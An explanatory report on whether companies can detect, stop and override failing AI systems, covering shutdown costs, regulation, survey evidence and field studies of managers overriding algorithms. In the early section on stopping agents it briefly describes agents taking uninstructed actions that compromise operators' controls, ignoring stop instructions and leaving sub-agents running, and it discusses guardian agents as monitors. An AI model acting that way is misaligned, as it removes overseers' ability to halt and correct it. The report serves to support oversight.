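An AI agent leaves more behind. By the time a clerk stops a payment agent, it may have queued 30 transfers at the bank, emailed a dozen suppliers and changed several account numbers in the supplier database. Switching off the model does not cancel the transfers or correct the account numbers. The agent may also have started other agents, which carry on working. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a document by the standards institute and two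 US security agencies, the definition of an agent covers systems with several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for AI in general.)

Stopping an agent properly therefore means cutting off its access to every system it can act in. If an engineer has to revoke access in four systems one after another, at five minutes each, t3 is up to 20 minutes. At $830 a minute, the delay could cost about $16,600. With one switch that cuts off all four in a minute, the delay would cost $830. A single switch is only possible if the company keeps an up-to-date list of the agent's accounts and permissions.

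The agencies' guidance covers incidents in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. An agent that has already ignored one restriction may also ignore an instruction to stop, so the company should be able to stop it from outside, with something like the hardware limits on the Hong Kong payroll agent described earlier.

Some companies use other AI systems to supervise their agents. Deloitte describes "guardian agents" that monitor, test and restrict other agents. These guardians can react much faster than a person, which reduces t1. But a guardian built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, and a company that relies on a guardian has to detect the guardian's failures as well as the agent's.

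### Repairing the damage

Stopping a system does not reverse what it has done. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions. In 37 stocks, prices had also moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

To repair the damage, a company needs to know which decisions the faulty system made. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 20 applicants a day for 15 working days before anyone notices. The company can reconsider all 300 if it has kept the applications and the system's decisions. If it has deleted them, it can't help the people it has already turned away, and harm that was reversible becomes part of F. NIST also advises companies to preserve material for later technical and legal reviews, so staff should not wipe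 a faulty system in their hurry to get a clean one running.

A company needs a plan for repair because a fault can continue to do damage after the system has stopped. If a payment agent has saved a fraudster's account number in the supplier database, the clerks who take over will send the next payment to that account.

### Another way to do the work

The loss model leaves out the disruption caused by stopping the system, which can make people reluctant to stop it. In the earlier payment example, the system handled about 500 invoices a month, or 25 every working day. If the company has kept only one clerk who can process invoices by hand, and she manages 15 a day, the backlog will grow by 10 a day. After two weeks, suppliers will be waiting for payment on 100 invoices. A finance director who expects this may leave the system running despite doubts about it.

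NIST recommends that companies regularly review their plans for backup systems and work out in advance what else will be affected when they switch off an AI system. The fallback can be as simple as having clerks take over from an AI system that pays suppliers. They could first pay only the suppliers a delay would hurt most, such as small family firms, and pay the large ones later.

A company can sometimes reduce a system's influence without stopping it. Dixon's model combines the AI's recommendation with one from an established method that the company has tested separately, and gives the AI a weight α between 0 and 1:

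decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

Suppose the AI recommends ordering 1,000 boxes and the company's old forecasting method recommends 600. If α, the weight given to the AI's recommendation, is 0.5, the company orders 800. If the AI's recent record gets worse, the company might lower α to 0.25 and order 700. At α = 0, it uses only the old method and orders 600.

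In Dixon's simulations, moving immediately towards the established method worked best when the AI was persistently poor, while a policy that kept adjusting the weight did best overall when the AI's quality varied. Dixon used his own measure of success, and the policies might rank differently under another measure. The approach also works only for quantities. A company can order 700 boxes as a compromise, but it can't deal with a possibly fraudulent invoice by paying part of it. The company must also keep the old method available after it adopts the AI.

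### When to restart

If a company has no rule for restarting an AI system, the decision to restart tends to depend on who is complaining about the backlog. NIST suggests finding the root cause of the failure and setting criteria that a repaired system must meet. The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends checking and strengthening the controls on an agent before it resumes work.

A company could, for example, restart a payment system with a person approving every invoice, and let it pay invoices without approval again only if it makes no more than three mistakes in the first 100. A properly repaired system with an error rate of 1% would pass this test 98% of the time. A system that still made mistakes on 10% of invoices would pass less than 1% of the time. The test would take four days at 25 invoices a day. If the company required a perfect record, a properly repaired system would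 fail almost two-thirds of the time.

After finding the immediate cause of a failure, a company may still need to check its other systems for similar risks. After the $7.5 million loss in October 2011, Knight made changes that would prevent the same accident, such as adding a check of the test data to its disaster recovery list, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response. Knight's far larger failure came ten months after the first loss.

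### What the rules require

As of December 2026, some financial firms have a binding duty to control automated trading, but the main European duties on overriding AI do not apply yet. Much of the rest is voluntary guidance.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it addresses | What it says about overriding | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly companies that supply high-risk AI | The system must let people detect anomalies, reverse outputs and stop it safely | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
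| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Companies that use high-risk AI | They must appoint capable overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Market Access Rule | Brokers and dealers with access to markets | Controls must block erroneous orders and orders above set limits | Binding |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Firms must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Binding |
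| NIST framework, Manage 2.4 | Any organisation that uses AI | Someone should have the responsibility and the means to bypass or deactivate a failing system | Voluntary |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Mainly organisations that train or test advanced agents | They should detect, shut down and contain unwanted activity | Voluntary |

Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about design. A supplier can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for its customer to put in place, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

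The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of companies that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a company has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. These duties cover much of what a company needs, including monitoring, authority and records. But the article sets no threshold for raising an alarm and no time limit for stopping the system. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how the company should keep working while the system is stopped or when it may restart it.

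Both articles were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's timeline gives the same dates. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

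Even after those dates, the duties will not cover every high-risk system. A system in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although suppliers and public authorities must ensure that systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that installs a hiring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for years without having to meet either article. The Act's oversight duties are also meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights rather than the company's money, so they would do little to prevent a loss like Knight's.

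The US Market Access Rule does aim to prevent such losses, and it applies whether or not the software is AI. Brokers must have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC (2013) announced the first enforcement action under the rule, in which Knight would pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the failure had cost.

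Knight had believed it was complying with the rule. Its staff listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an honest mistake. The case shows that a company can document, review and sign off on its controls without finding out whether it can stop its most dangerous system.

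Since January 2018, EU trading rules have required a kill function that cancels unexecuted orders. It would have helped Knight only partly, because it does not reverse completed trades. Someone would also have had to disconnect the router to stop it from sending new orders.

NIST's guidance, which companies are not legally required to follow, covers more of the process than the AI Act's two articles do. Under Manage 2.4 of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST suggests that companies assign responsibilities, set thresholds for deactivation, keep backup systems and set criteria for putting a system back into use. NIST says its suggestions are not a checklist or a set of steps to follow in full, and it is revising the framework.

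Supervisors can give guidance more force. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the US, has published a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI in areas such as lending and payments. It covers human control, performance monitoring and resilience, and sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. The OCC presents these controls as illustrative rather than mandatory, but a bank that expects an examiner to ask who can stop its payment agent has good reason to establish this before the examination.

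Responsibility is also often unclear when one company builds the model, another turns it into a product and a third uses it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, and lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. Until rules or standards define these responsibilities, a company that rents an AI agent needs a contract that states who can stop the agent, who must report a fault, and how quickly the supplier must respond, including outside working hours.

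## How many companies can detect and stop a failing AI system?

Few companies have shown that they can stop a failing AI system, judging by their own specialists' reports. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people worldwide who audit, secure and govern technology. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed it could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

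### How long stopping would take

Of the 39% of respondents who estimated how long their organisation would take to stop its AI, about four in five said 60 minutes or less. Far more respondents didn't know than gave a longer time. The true share whose organisation could stop its AI within an hour could therefore be anywhere from 32%, if none of those who didn't know work for such an organisation, to 88%, if all of them do. Both figures assume that the respondents who gave a time are right.

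An hour is too long for the fastest systems. The broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, and it could truthfully have answered "within 60 minutes". ISACA asked only about halting the system, so respondents may also have left out the time it takes to notice a problem. The question also covered only security incidents, and a company whose security team watches for attackers day and night may have nobody checking whether a payment system has begun to misread invoices.

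ISACA polled 681 people in Europe from 6 to 22 February. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system, and 21% said within half an hour. The three-point difference between the 59% and the worldwide 56% could easily be chance. Only about 20% gave any other answer, which is too few to support ISACA's suggestion that a malfunctioning system could run unchecked for over half an hour in most organisations.

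Past incidents suggest that serious failures can last much longer than an hour. IBM (2026), which sells AI systems and software for governing them, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives from January to April. Their organisations averaged 54 AI agent incidents in the previous year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. About nine of these (17%) were severe and took more than four hours to contain. At the $830 a minute given earlier for the ledger agent, a four-hour failure would cost about $200,000.

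A few companies with hundreds of incidents could have raised that average a lot. Containing an incident can also require work beyond stopping the system, such as finding every record that an agent has changed. A company might therefore stop an agent in ten minutes, as it told ISACA it could, and still need four hours to contain the incident.

### The 12% with a tested procedure

The 12% comes from ISACA's own article about the poll and counts only organisations that both document their process and test it regularly. In *The Readiness Gap*, published in Security Magazine, Nigro (2026), an ISACA board director, shortened this to 12% that "have actually tested a process for a controlled shutdown". Her description is broader, since it would also fit a company that held one drill two years ago or that practises without written instructions. The share of organisations that have ever tested a shutdown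 may therefore be higher than 12%, though the share that passed the test may be lower.

The share with an untested process is less clear. According to ISACA (2026), 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports from the same poll that only 20% had "any sort of process". If that 20% includes the 12%, another 8% have a process they don't test regularly, and about 41% have none or gave some other answer. If the 20% is a separate group with untested processes, 32% have a process and about 29% don't. The magazine's wording fits the first reading better. The true share with a process could then be anywhere from 20% to 59%, depending on how many of the respondents who didn't know work for organisations that have one.

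Survey respondents who don't know how quickly their company could stop an AI system may still work for a company that can stop it. A privacy lawyer, for example, doesn't need to know how to halt a payment agent if the engineer on duty does. Suppose a company employs ten ISACA members and only one, an engineer, knows how long stopping the system would take. If all ten respond, nine will say they don't know, although the company may be well prepared.

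An IT auditor's ignorance is more worrying, because part of her job is to check whether such procedures work. If she has never seen the result of a shutdown test, the company may not have run one. ISACA's results combine auditors with security, privacy and governance staff, so they don't show how many of the 56% should have known.

The ISACA poll also counts people rather than companies, so a bank with 40 IT auditors could supply 40 answers, while a small manufacturer without any could supply none. ISACA sells training and certificates in AI auditing, security and risk, so it benefits from evidence that companies are unprepared. But that interest is unlikely to explain why over half of its respondents chose "don't know".

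### From a written policy to a tested one

Companies are much more likely to have written something down about AI than to have practised stopping it, as two further surveys help to show. IBM (2026) and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives in charge of AI at their organisations from April to June 2026. For the other, which IBM (2026) published in October, the research firm Censuswide questioned more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East.

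| What the survey measures | ISACA's poll of specialists | IBM's surveys of executives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written policy or rule | 38% have a formal, comprehensive AI policy; another 30% have a limited one | 73% of AI leaders have defined where human oversight is non-negotiable |
| A named owner | 59% named the board or executives, the technology chief or the security chief as responsible for harm; 20% didn't know | 61% of AI leaders say decision rights are clear and consistently applied; 98% of the European and Middle Eastern executives have assigned AI risk at board level |
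| A technical means of pausing AI | No figure | Probably under 30% of AI leaders outside the most successful group |
| A documented shutdown or override process | 20% or 32%, depending on the reading; 39% didn't know | No figure |
| A documented process, tested regularly | 12% | No figure |
| A stopping time | 39% gave one; 32% said within an hour | No figure |

In ISACA's poll, 68% of respondents reported some kind of policy, but only 12% reported a regularly tested process. The same people answered all of these questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. Policies are also becoming more common, as only 28% had a formal, comprehensive one in 2025.

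The last row breaks the pattern, because more than three times as many respondents could say how long stopping a system would take as had a regularly tested process. Testing is the obvious way to learn that time, yet at least 27% of all respondents gave one without having such a process. Some may have learned it from a real incident or an informal drill, but many were probably guessing.

The person named as an AI system's owner may not be able to control it. In IBM's survey of technology executives, two-thirds said their organisations held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Among the AI leaders, 73% had defined where people must oversee AI but only 61% had clear and consistent decision rights, so at least 12% had the first without the second.

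The "under 30%" in the table is inferred from a ratio, because IBM's announcement did not give the underlying percentages. IBM found that "high-impact" AI leaders, whose organisations reported better results, were nearly four times as likely as the rest to say that they could quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. If "nearly four times" means at least 3.5, at most 29% of the rest said yes, even if every high-impact leader did. If 80% of the high-impact leaders said yes, the share among the rest would be at most 23%.

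This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring override capacity, because pausing a system without disrupting operations requires another way to do the work. But it is still a self-assessment by people whose job is to make AI succeed. IBM found that the high-impact group had both better results and better control, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, since well-run companies tend to do many things well.

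IBM more strongly suggests a causal effect in its survey of technology executives. Compared with organisations that rely on manual governance, those that build control into their AI systems reportedly had 25% fewer incidents and deployed 16 times as many agents. If both comparisons are between the same two groups, the organisations with built-in controls had about 1/21 as many incidents per agent. That difference is too large to attribute to controls alone. These organisations probably use many of their agents for simple tasks, or count incidents differently.

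### The headline about banks

The often-repeated figure in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* comes from a survey question that couldn't measure how many banks lack them. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, sponsored the April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals. Its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) gives the question as "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?"

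Of the four possible answers, 87 people (38%) chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 79 (34%) chose kill-switch protocols. The other 64 (28%) chose either compensating customers or preparing for attacks designed to fool the AI. American Banker's 72% is the sum of the first two groups.

The shares add up to 100%, so each respondent must have picked one area. A banker whose employer tests its kill switch every month would have to pick kill-switch protocols if the bank were even better at the other three. A banker whose employer has no kill switch might pick regulatory reporting if that were worse. So the survey can't show how many banks lack a kill switch, and the true share could be higher or lower than 34%.

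The sponsor, Wolters Kluwer (2026), introduced the change in meaning in its press release of 28 May, which said that 34.35% of respondents reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline added the 38% who chose regulatory reporting and presented the share of bankers as a share of banks, although the article itself describes the question correctly. An accurate headline would be that a third of the bankers surveyed consider kill switches the weakest part of their bank's response to AI incidents.

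More people chose kill-switch protocols than chose customer compensation and attacks combined. The gap between kill-switch protocols and regulatory reporting is small enough to be due to chance.

Two consultants whom American Banker interviewed doubt that having a kill switch is the main difficulty. Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, says a kill switch that a bank hasn't tested in production "isn't a control". Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, thinks most institutions have never defined what abnormal AI behaviour looks like, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done. Neither gives figures, but Meghji's description matches what happened at Knight, where the emails about the fault went largely unread.

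### Who would notice a failure

Surveys measure detection even less well than shutdown. Most measure whether companies know which AI systems are running, but that is only the first requirement for noticing that one has failed.

*The State of AI 2026* (2026), an Osterman Research report commissioned by the data-management company AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for the activity of AI agents that staff use without permission. The share that couldn't tell whether employees were using unapproved AI tools of any kind rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. These figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because companies probably overestimate how much unapproved AI use they can see more often than they underestimate it.

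In IBM's survey, 70% of technology executives similarly said that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. The question covered all technology, so some of these deployments may have been ordinary software.

Another large survey asked directly about losing control of AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026) attributes a survey of the same size, covering 11 markets, to Avanade, a technology consultancy that helps companies adopt AI. The two are almost certainly the same survey, because Pogorelec quotes Avanade's chief executive on the results.

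Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% said they had lost sight, control or track of agents' permissions, and 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems. A company that has lost track of an agent's permissions can't be sure of cutting off all of the agent's access.

In ISACA's poll, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence. Only 11% of European respondents were completely confident. Far more respondents were highly confident than had a regularly tested process (12%), perhaps because security staff already investigate other kinds of incident and expect the same methods to work.

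None of these results shows how many companies measure their AI systems' errors and have set an error level that triggers an alarm. IBM asked its AI leaders about stopping AI initiatives that fail to deliver value, and only 31% considered clear thresholds for doing so critical to success. This doesn't show how many have error alarms, because a company can readily cancel unprofitable AI projects and still have no alarm on the ones it keeps.

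### Whether people approve AI actions first

A company that requires approval for each action has less need to stop its AI quickly. In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they take effect. Another 26% said people review selected actions afterwards, 11% said people step in only when alerted, and 20% didn't know. Europeans reported prior approval slightly more often, at 40%.

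Three surveys of business leaders produced very different figures for how many companies let AI act without approval. They are the Avanade survey, Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, and a survey by the IT services company TCS, which appears in Gadgets Magazine's *EXECUTIVES LIKE AI'S PRODUCTIVITY BOOST, BUT FEW TRUST IT TO ACT* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
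| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCS, reported by Gadgets Magazine | 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries | The company lets AI agents execute decisions without human approval | 10% |
| Deloitte | 3,500 senior leaders worldwide | The company lets AI execute decisions or actions without human approval, to at least a moderate degree | 40% |
| Avanade, reported by Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | Their team's AI can act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |

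The share rises as the question gets broader. TCS asked about agents executing decisions. Deloitte included all AI and any action, such as sending a reminder to a customer. Avanade also counted AI that follows set rules without routine review, and one of its five categories was robotic process automation, often software that copies data between programs. A company whose software files invoices automatically but whose finance director approves every payment could answer no to TCS and yes to Avanade.

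Avanade's figures also reflect what managers believe about their own teams' systems. Conversational AI and virtual agents had the highest figure, 59%, and standalone tools for writing text or code had the lowest, 54%. That range is surprisingly narrow for such different technologies. Some managers may have given the same answer for every type because they didn't know the details.

In Avanade's survey, 87% of respondents said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Almost anyone would say their controls could be better, so this is poor evidence that the controls are failing. The same share wanted AI projects to be authorised faster, and 91% of those people thought the approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI should be more effective. These wishes are compatible, since a finance director who waits six weeks for permission to test an invoice tool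 may reasonably want the approval process to be both quicker and better at spotting risks.

IBM's survey of AI leaders suggests that companies that let AI act alone can often stop it too. Among high-impact leaders, 96% said AI output can trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the others, and the high-impact group was also much better at pausing its systems. However, if no more than 29% of the other leaders could quickly pause AI without disruption, then at least 11% of them had AI that could act by itself but that they couldn't pause this way. The true share is probably higher, because 11% assumes that every leader who could pause AI also let it act autonomously.

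### Executives and specialists give different answers

Executives report clearer responsibility for AI than do the specialists who would investigate a failure. In IBM's survey of European and Middle Eastern executives, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a dedicated board committee for AI. In ISACA's European poll, only 38% of specialists said the board or an executive would be ultimately accountable if an AI system caused harm, and 20% didn't know who would be.

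Some of this 60-point gap arises because the two surveys asked different questions. A board can be responsible for AI risk in general while the technology chief answers for a particular failure. The surveys also covered different countries and companies. But assigning responsibility is of limited use during an incident if specialists don't know who holds it. An engineer who finds a fault at 2 a.m. needs to know which person to call for permission to stop the system, because a committee that meets four times a year can't give it in time.

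The executives IBM surveyed also disagreed about who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. IBM interprets this as a lack of consensus on accountability, but the disagreement may be between companies rather than within them. If six companies each made a different person responsible, each role would get about 17% of the answers, even though every company had a clear owner. Deloitte's question is more useful here because it asked about the respondent's own company, and 23% said accountability for a bad outcome was unclear. Similarly, 20% in ISACA's poll didn't know who would be responsible. In Avanade's survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

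In IBM's European and Middle Eastern survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached the board or top management in the past year. Of the organisations concerned, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. The others weren't necessarily negligent, as some incidents require repairing the system rather than changing the policy.

When these executives want to deploy AI faster than their governance can keep up, 56% continue within agreed risk limits and 33% wait. Those limits only work if someone can enforce them. Yet only 29% of the executives expected to need the ability to halt agents immediately across the whole company by 2027, when they expect agents to make more decisions without approval at each step. That share may be low because other executives already have this ability. IBM may also have limited how many items each person could pick, since no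 item on the list got more than 33%.

A better survey would ask an executive and the engineer on duty at each company the same question. It could then compare both answers with the result of a drill.

### Sectors and company sizes

The available figures give little basis for comparing industries. Wolters Kluwer surveyed only banks, and its question about the weakest area can't be compared with ISACA's question about how long it takes to stop an AI system. The figures are consistent with banks being better prepared than other companies, because regulators already examine their models, or less prepared relative to how much AI they use.

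The evidence on company size is slightly better. In Avanade's survey, 90% of respondents at companies with revenues between $500 million and $5 billion wanted a better approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI, compared with 70% at larger companies. The overall figure was 87%, so about 15% of respondents, or roughly 540 people, must have worked at the larger companies. That is enough people to rule out chance as the explanation for the 20-point gap.

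*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The largest companies' greater satisfaction is therefore not due to having less AI to control. It may be because they can more easily afford staff to monitor AI around the clock, although satisfied managers could also be overconfident. Avanade left out companies with revenues below $500 million, where one IT technician may be the only person who could switch off an agent.

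## When managers override AI, are the results better?

Managers' overrides usually don't improve results, at least with the prediction tools that researchers have tested in the field. At a car parts retailer, overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, although managers did better than the algorithm on new products. Overrides tend to help when a manager has relevant information that the system lacks, or when a missed error would do far more harm than a needless override.

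### A year-long trial at a car parts retailer

The best evidence comes from *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), a study at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's stores have limited shelf space, so an algorithm used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history to flag poorly performing products for removal. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the buyers who chose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations.

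To test whether the buyers were right, the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products. In ordinary company records, overrides can look harmful even when they help, because managers may override mostly in difficult cases. Choosing the stores at random avoided this problem.

Buyers' overrides of the algorithm reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market. The algorithm did better only on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. Overrides on those products must have reduced profitability by more than the 5.77% average.

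Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the split to the buyers' private information. A new part has no sales history for the algorithm to use. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its replacement parts and order them directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore learn which new parts are in demand before an independent retailer has sold many. The retailer's buyers can ask the manufacturers, and interviews confirmed that they routinely do. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the retailer's own records probably contain most of what a buyer could find out.

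This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. The buyers overrode the algorithm by keeping products it had flagged for removal, and it was probably least accurate on new ones. A simple rule, such as never removing a part in its first two years, might have produced much of the 23% gain without any private information. A third group of stores that followed such a rule would have helped to settle the question.

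How the company should divide the work between buyers and the algorithm depends on what caused the gain. If it was the buyers' information, the company should collect that information and use it in more decisions. George Mason University suggests letting buyers choose which products to carry and letting the algorithm allocate them to stores. If the algorithm was just bad at judging new products, the company could fix the algorithm or stop using it for those products.

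### When an override pays

A manager can be good at spotting an AI system's errors and still make the results worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A manager overrides 120, fixing 40 errors but replacing 80 correct decisions with wrong ones. Errors rise from 100 to 140.

This manager is skilled at spotting the system's errors. She found more than three times as many as the 12 or so she would have found by picking 120 decisions at random. But the system is right so often that two-thirds of the decisions she overrode were correct.

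Whether she should have overridden the system depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong about a particular decision, c the cost of a needless override, and m the cost of a missed error. If she overrides, she loses c whenever the AI was right, which is (1 − p)c on average. If she accepts, she loses m whenever the AI was wrong, or pm on average. Overriding pays if pm is greater than (1 − p)c, which is the same as:

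p > c/(c + m)

If missing an AI error and overriding a correct decision are equally harmful, more than 50% of a manager's overrides must be right for them to do more good than harm. Only a third of this manager's overrides were right, so she did more harm than good. But if a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless override, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%, and the same overrides are well worth making.

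| What the manager does | AI errors left | Correct decisions spoiled | Total cost if c = 1 and m = 1 | Total cost if c = 1 and m = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Overrides 120 at random | 88 | 108 | 196 | 1,868 |
| Overrides 120, using her judgement | 60 | 80 | 140 | 1,280 |
| Overrides everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

In the last column, overriding every decision is cheapest. The system is wrong about 10% of the time, twice the threshold, so the company shouldn't let it make these decisions unless someone can identify which ones are safe to leave to it.

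The rule explains why overriding AI often makes routine decisions worse. Suppose an AI system approves a $30 taxi claim. If querying a valid claim wastes $15 of staff time and paying a false one loses $30, a manager should step in only if she thinks the chance that the claim is false is above one in three. Suppose the system also approves a $40,000 payment to a supplier with new bank details. A phone call and a day's delay might cost $50, while paying a fraudster could lose the full $40,000. She should hold the payment if she thinks the chance of fraud is above about one in 800.

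High stakes alone don't lower the threshold for overriding an AI system. If rejecting a good acquisition would cost a company as much as making a bad one, the threshold is 50% whether the amount at stake is €10,000 or €10 million. An executive who overrides the system because a decision is important has a good reason only if a missed error would be much worse than a needless override. Holding a payment does little harm because she can release it the next day, but if she rejects an acquisition, she may never get another chance at it.

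The rule also assumes that overriding a wrong decision corrects it. This is true of yes-or-no decisions, but a manager who rejects a price or a sales forecast may replace it with another wrong number. If she finds the right number only half the time, the 5% threshold rises to about 9%.

### Price cuts at Zara

The car parts buyers at least had useful information about some products. At the Spanish clothing chain Zara, managers overrode good recommendations largely because they were used to pursuing a different goal.

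Zara marks down its remaining stock at the end of each season, in sales that usually last 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country is responsible for the prices. In 2008, Zara tested software that recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software more widely but let managers overrule it. Their bonuses depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations.

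*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed the prices set in 56 countries during the winter 2010 sales.

| What the manager did | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Before the software arrived, managers usually cut a price when the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, and they kept doing so afterward. The chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving alone.

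A store can sometimes earn more by leaving stock unsold. Suppose it can sell 70 of its 100 remaining coats at €50, or all 100 at €30. The higher price brings in €3,500 and the lower one €3,000. Managers could see the 30 unsold coats in their weekly reports, but not the extra €500 from the higher price.

Workload also affected how often managers overrode the software. In the countries with Zara's own stores, each additional price that managers had to set for a product group raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points. In franchise countries, it lowered the chance by 1.5 points, perhaps because managers there were more willing to leave a complicated job to the software.

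Zara tried to fix the problem by changing what managers saw on the screen. In summer 2011, the software began to show clearance revenue as a share of the stock's full-price value. This had no clear effect. A manager who saw a figure of 43 couldn't tell whether that was good. In summer 2012, Zara added the same manager's figure for the same week and product group a year earlier. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to the managers of Zara's own stores.

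The largest improvement, 15 points, was among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. Those who had followed it most fell by 5 points. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since people with an unusually low figure in one season tend to move back towards the average in the next. Regression to the mean wouldn't explain the overall rise, but all the managers received the new screen at the same time, so the comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

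IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that Zara managers who deviated from the algorithm's recommendations more often earned less revenue. This is weaker evidence than the car parts trial, because Zara didn't ignore some overrides at random. A manager in a country where clothes were selling badly might have cut more prices and earned less, even if the cuts didn't reduce revenue. The 2008 pilot suggests that following the software raises revenue, but it covered only two countries.

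### Stocking other people's stores

Managers also override AI to please someone else. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe a study of a car parts retailer where a model recommended which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers could override it. Neither this account nor George Mason University's names the retailer, so the two studies may concern the same company.

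In the product category studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have. That leaves justified overrides in about 10% of decisions, or roughly one override in five. In another 10%, managers accepted a recommendation that they could perhaps have improved. By the break-even rule, a success rate of one in five pays only if a missed error costs about four times as much as a needless override. That could be true in this business, because drivers with a broken car will buy a part elsewhere rather than wait for it.

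Choi and her co-authors are more positive about the managers. They found that overrides improved decisions about new products and products with volatile demand, which fits the results of the car parts trial. But the managers were only slightly more likely to override the AI on those products. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, which raises an override rate of 48% to only about 50%.

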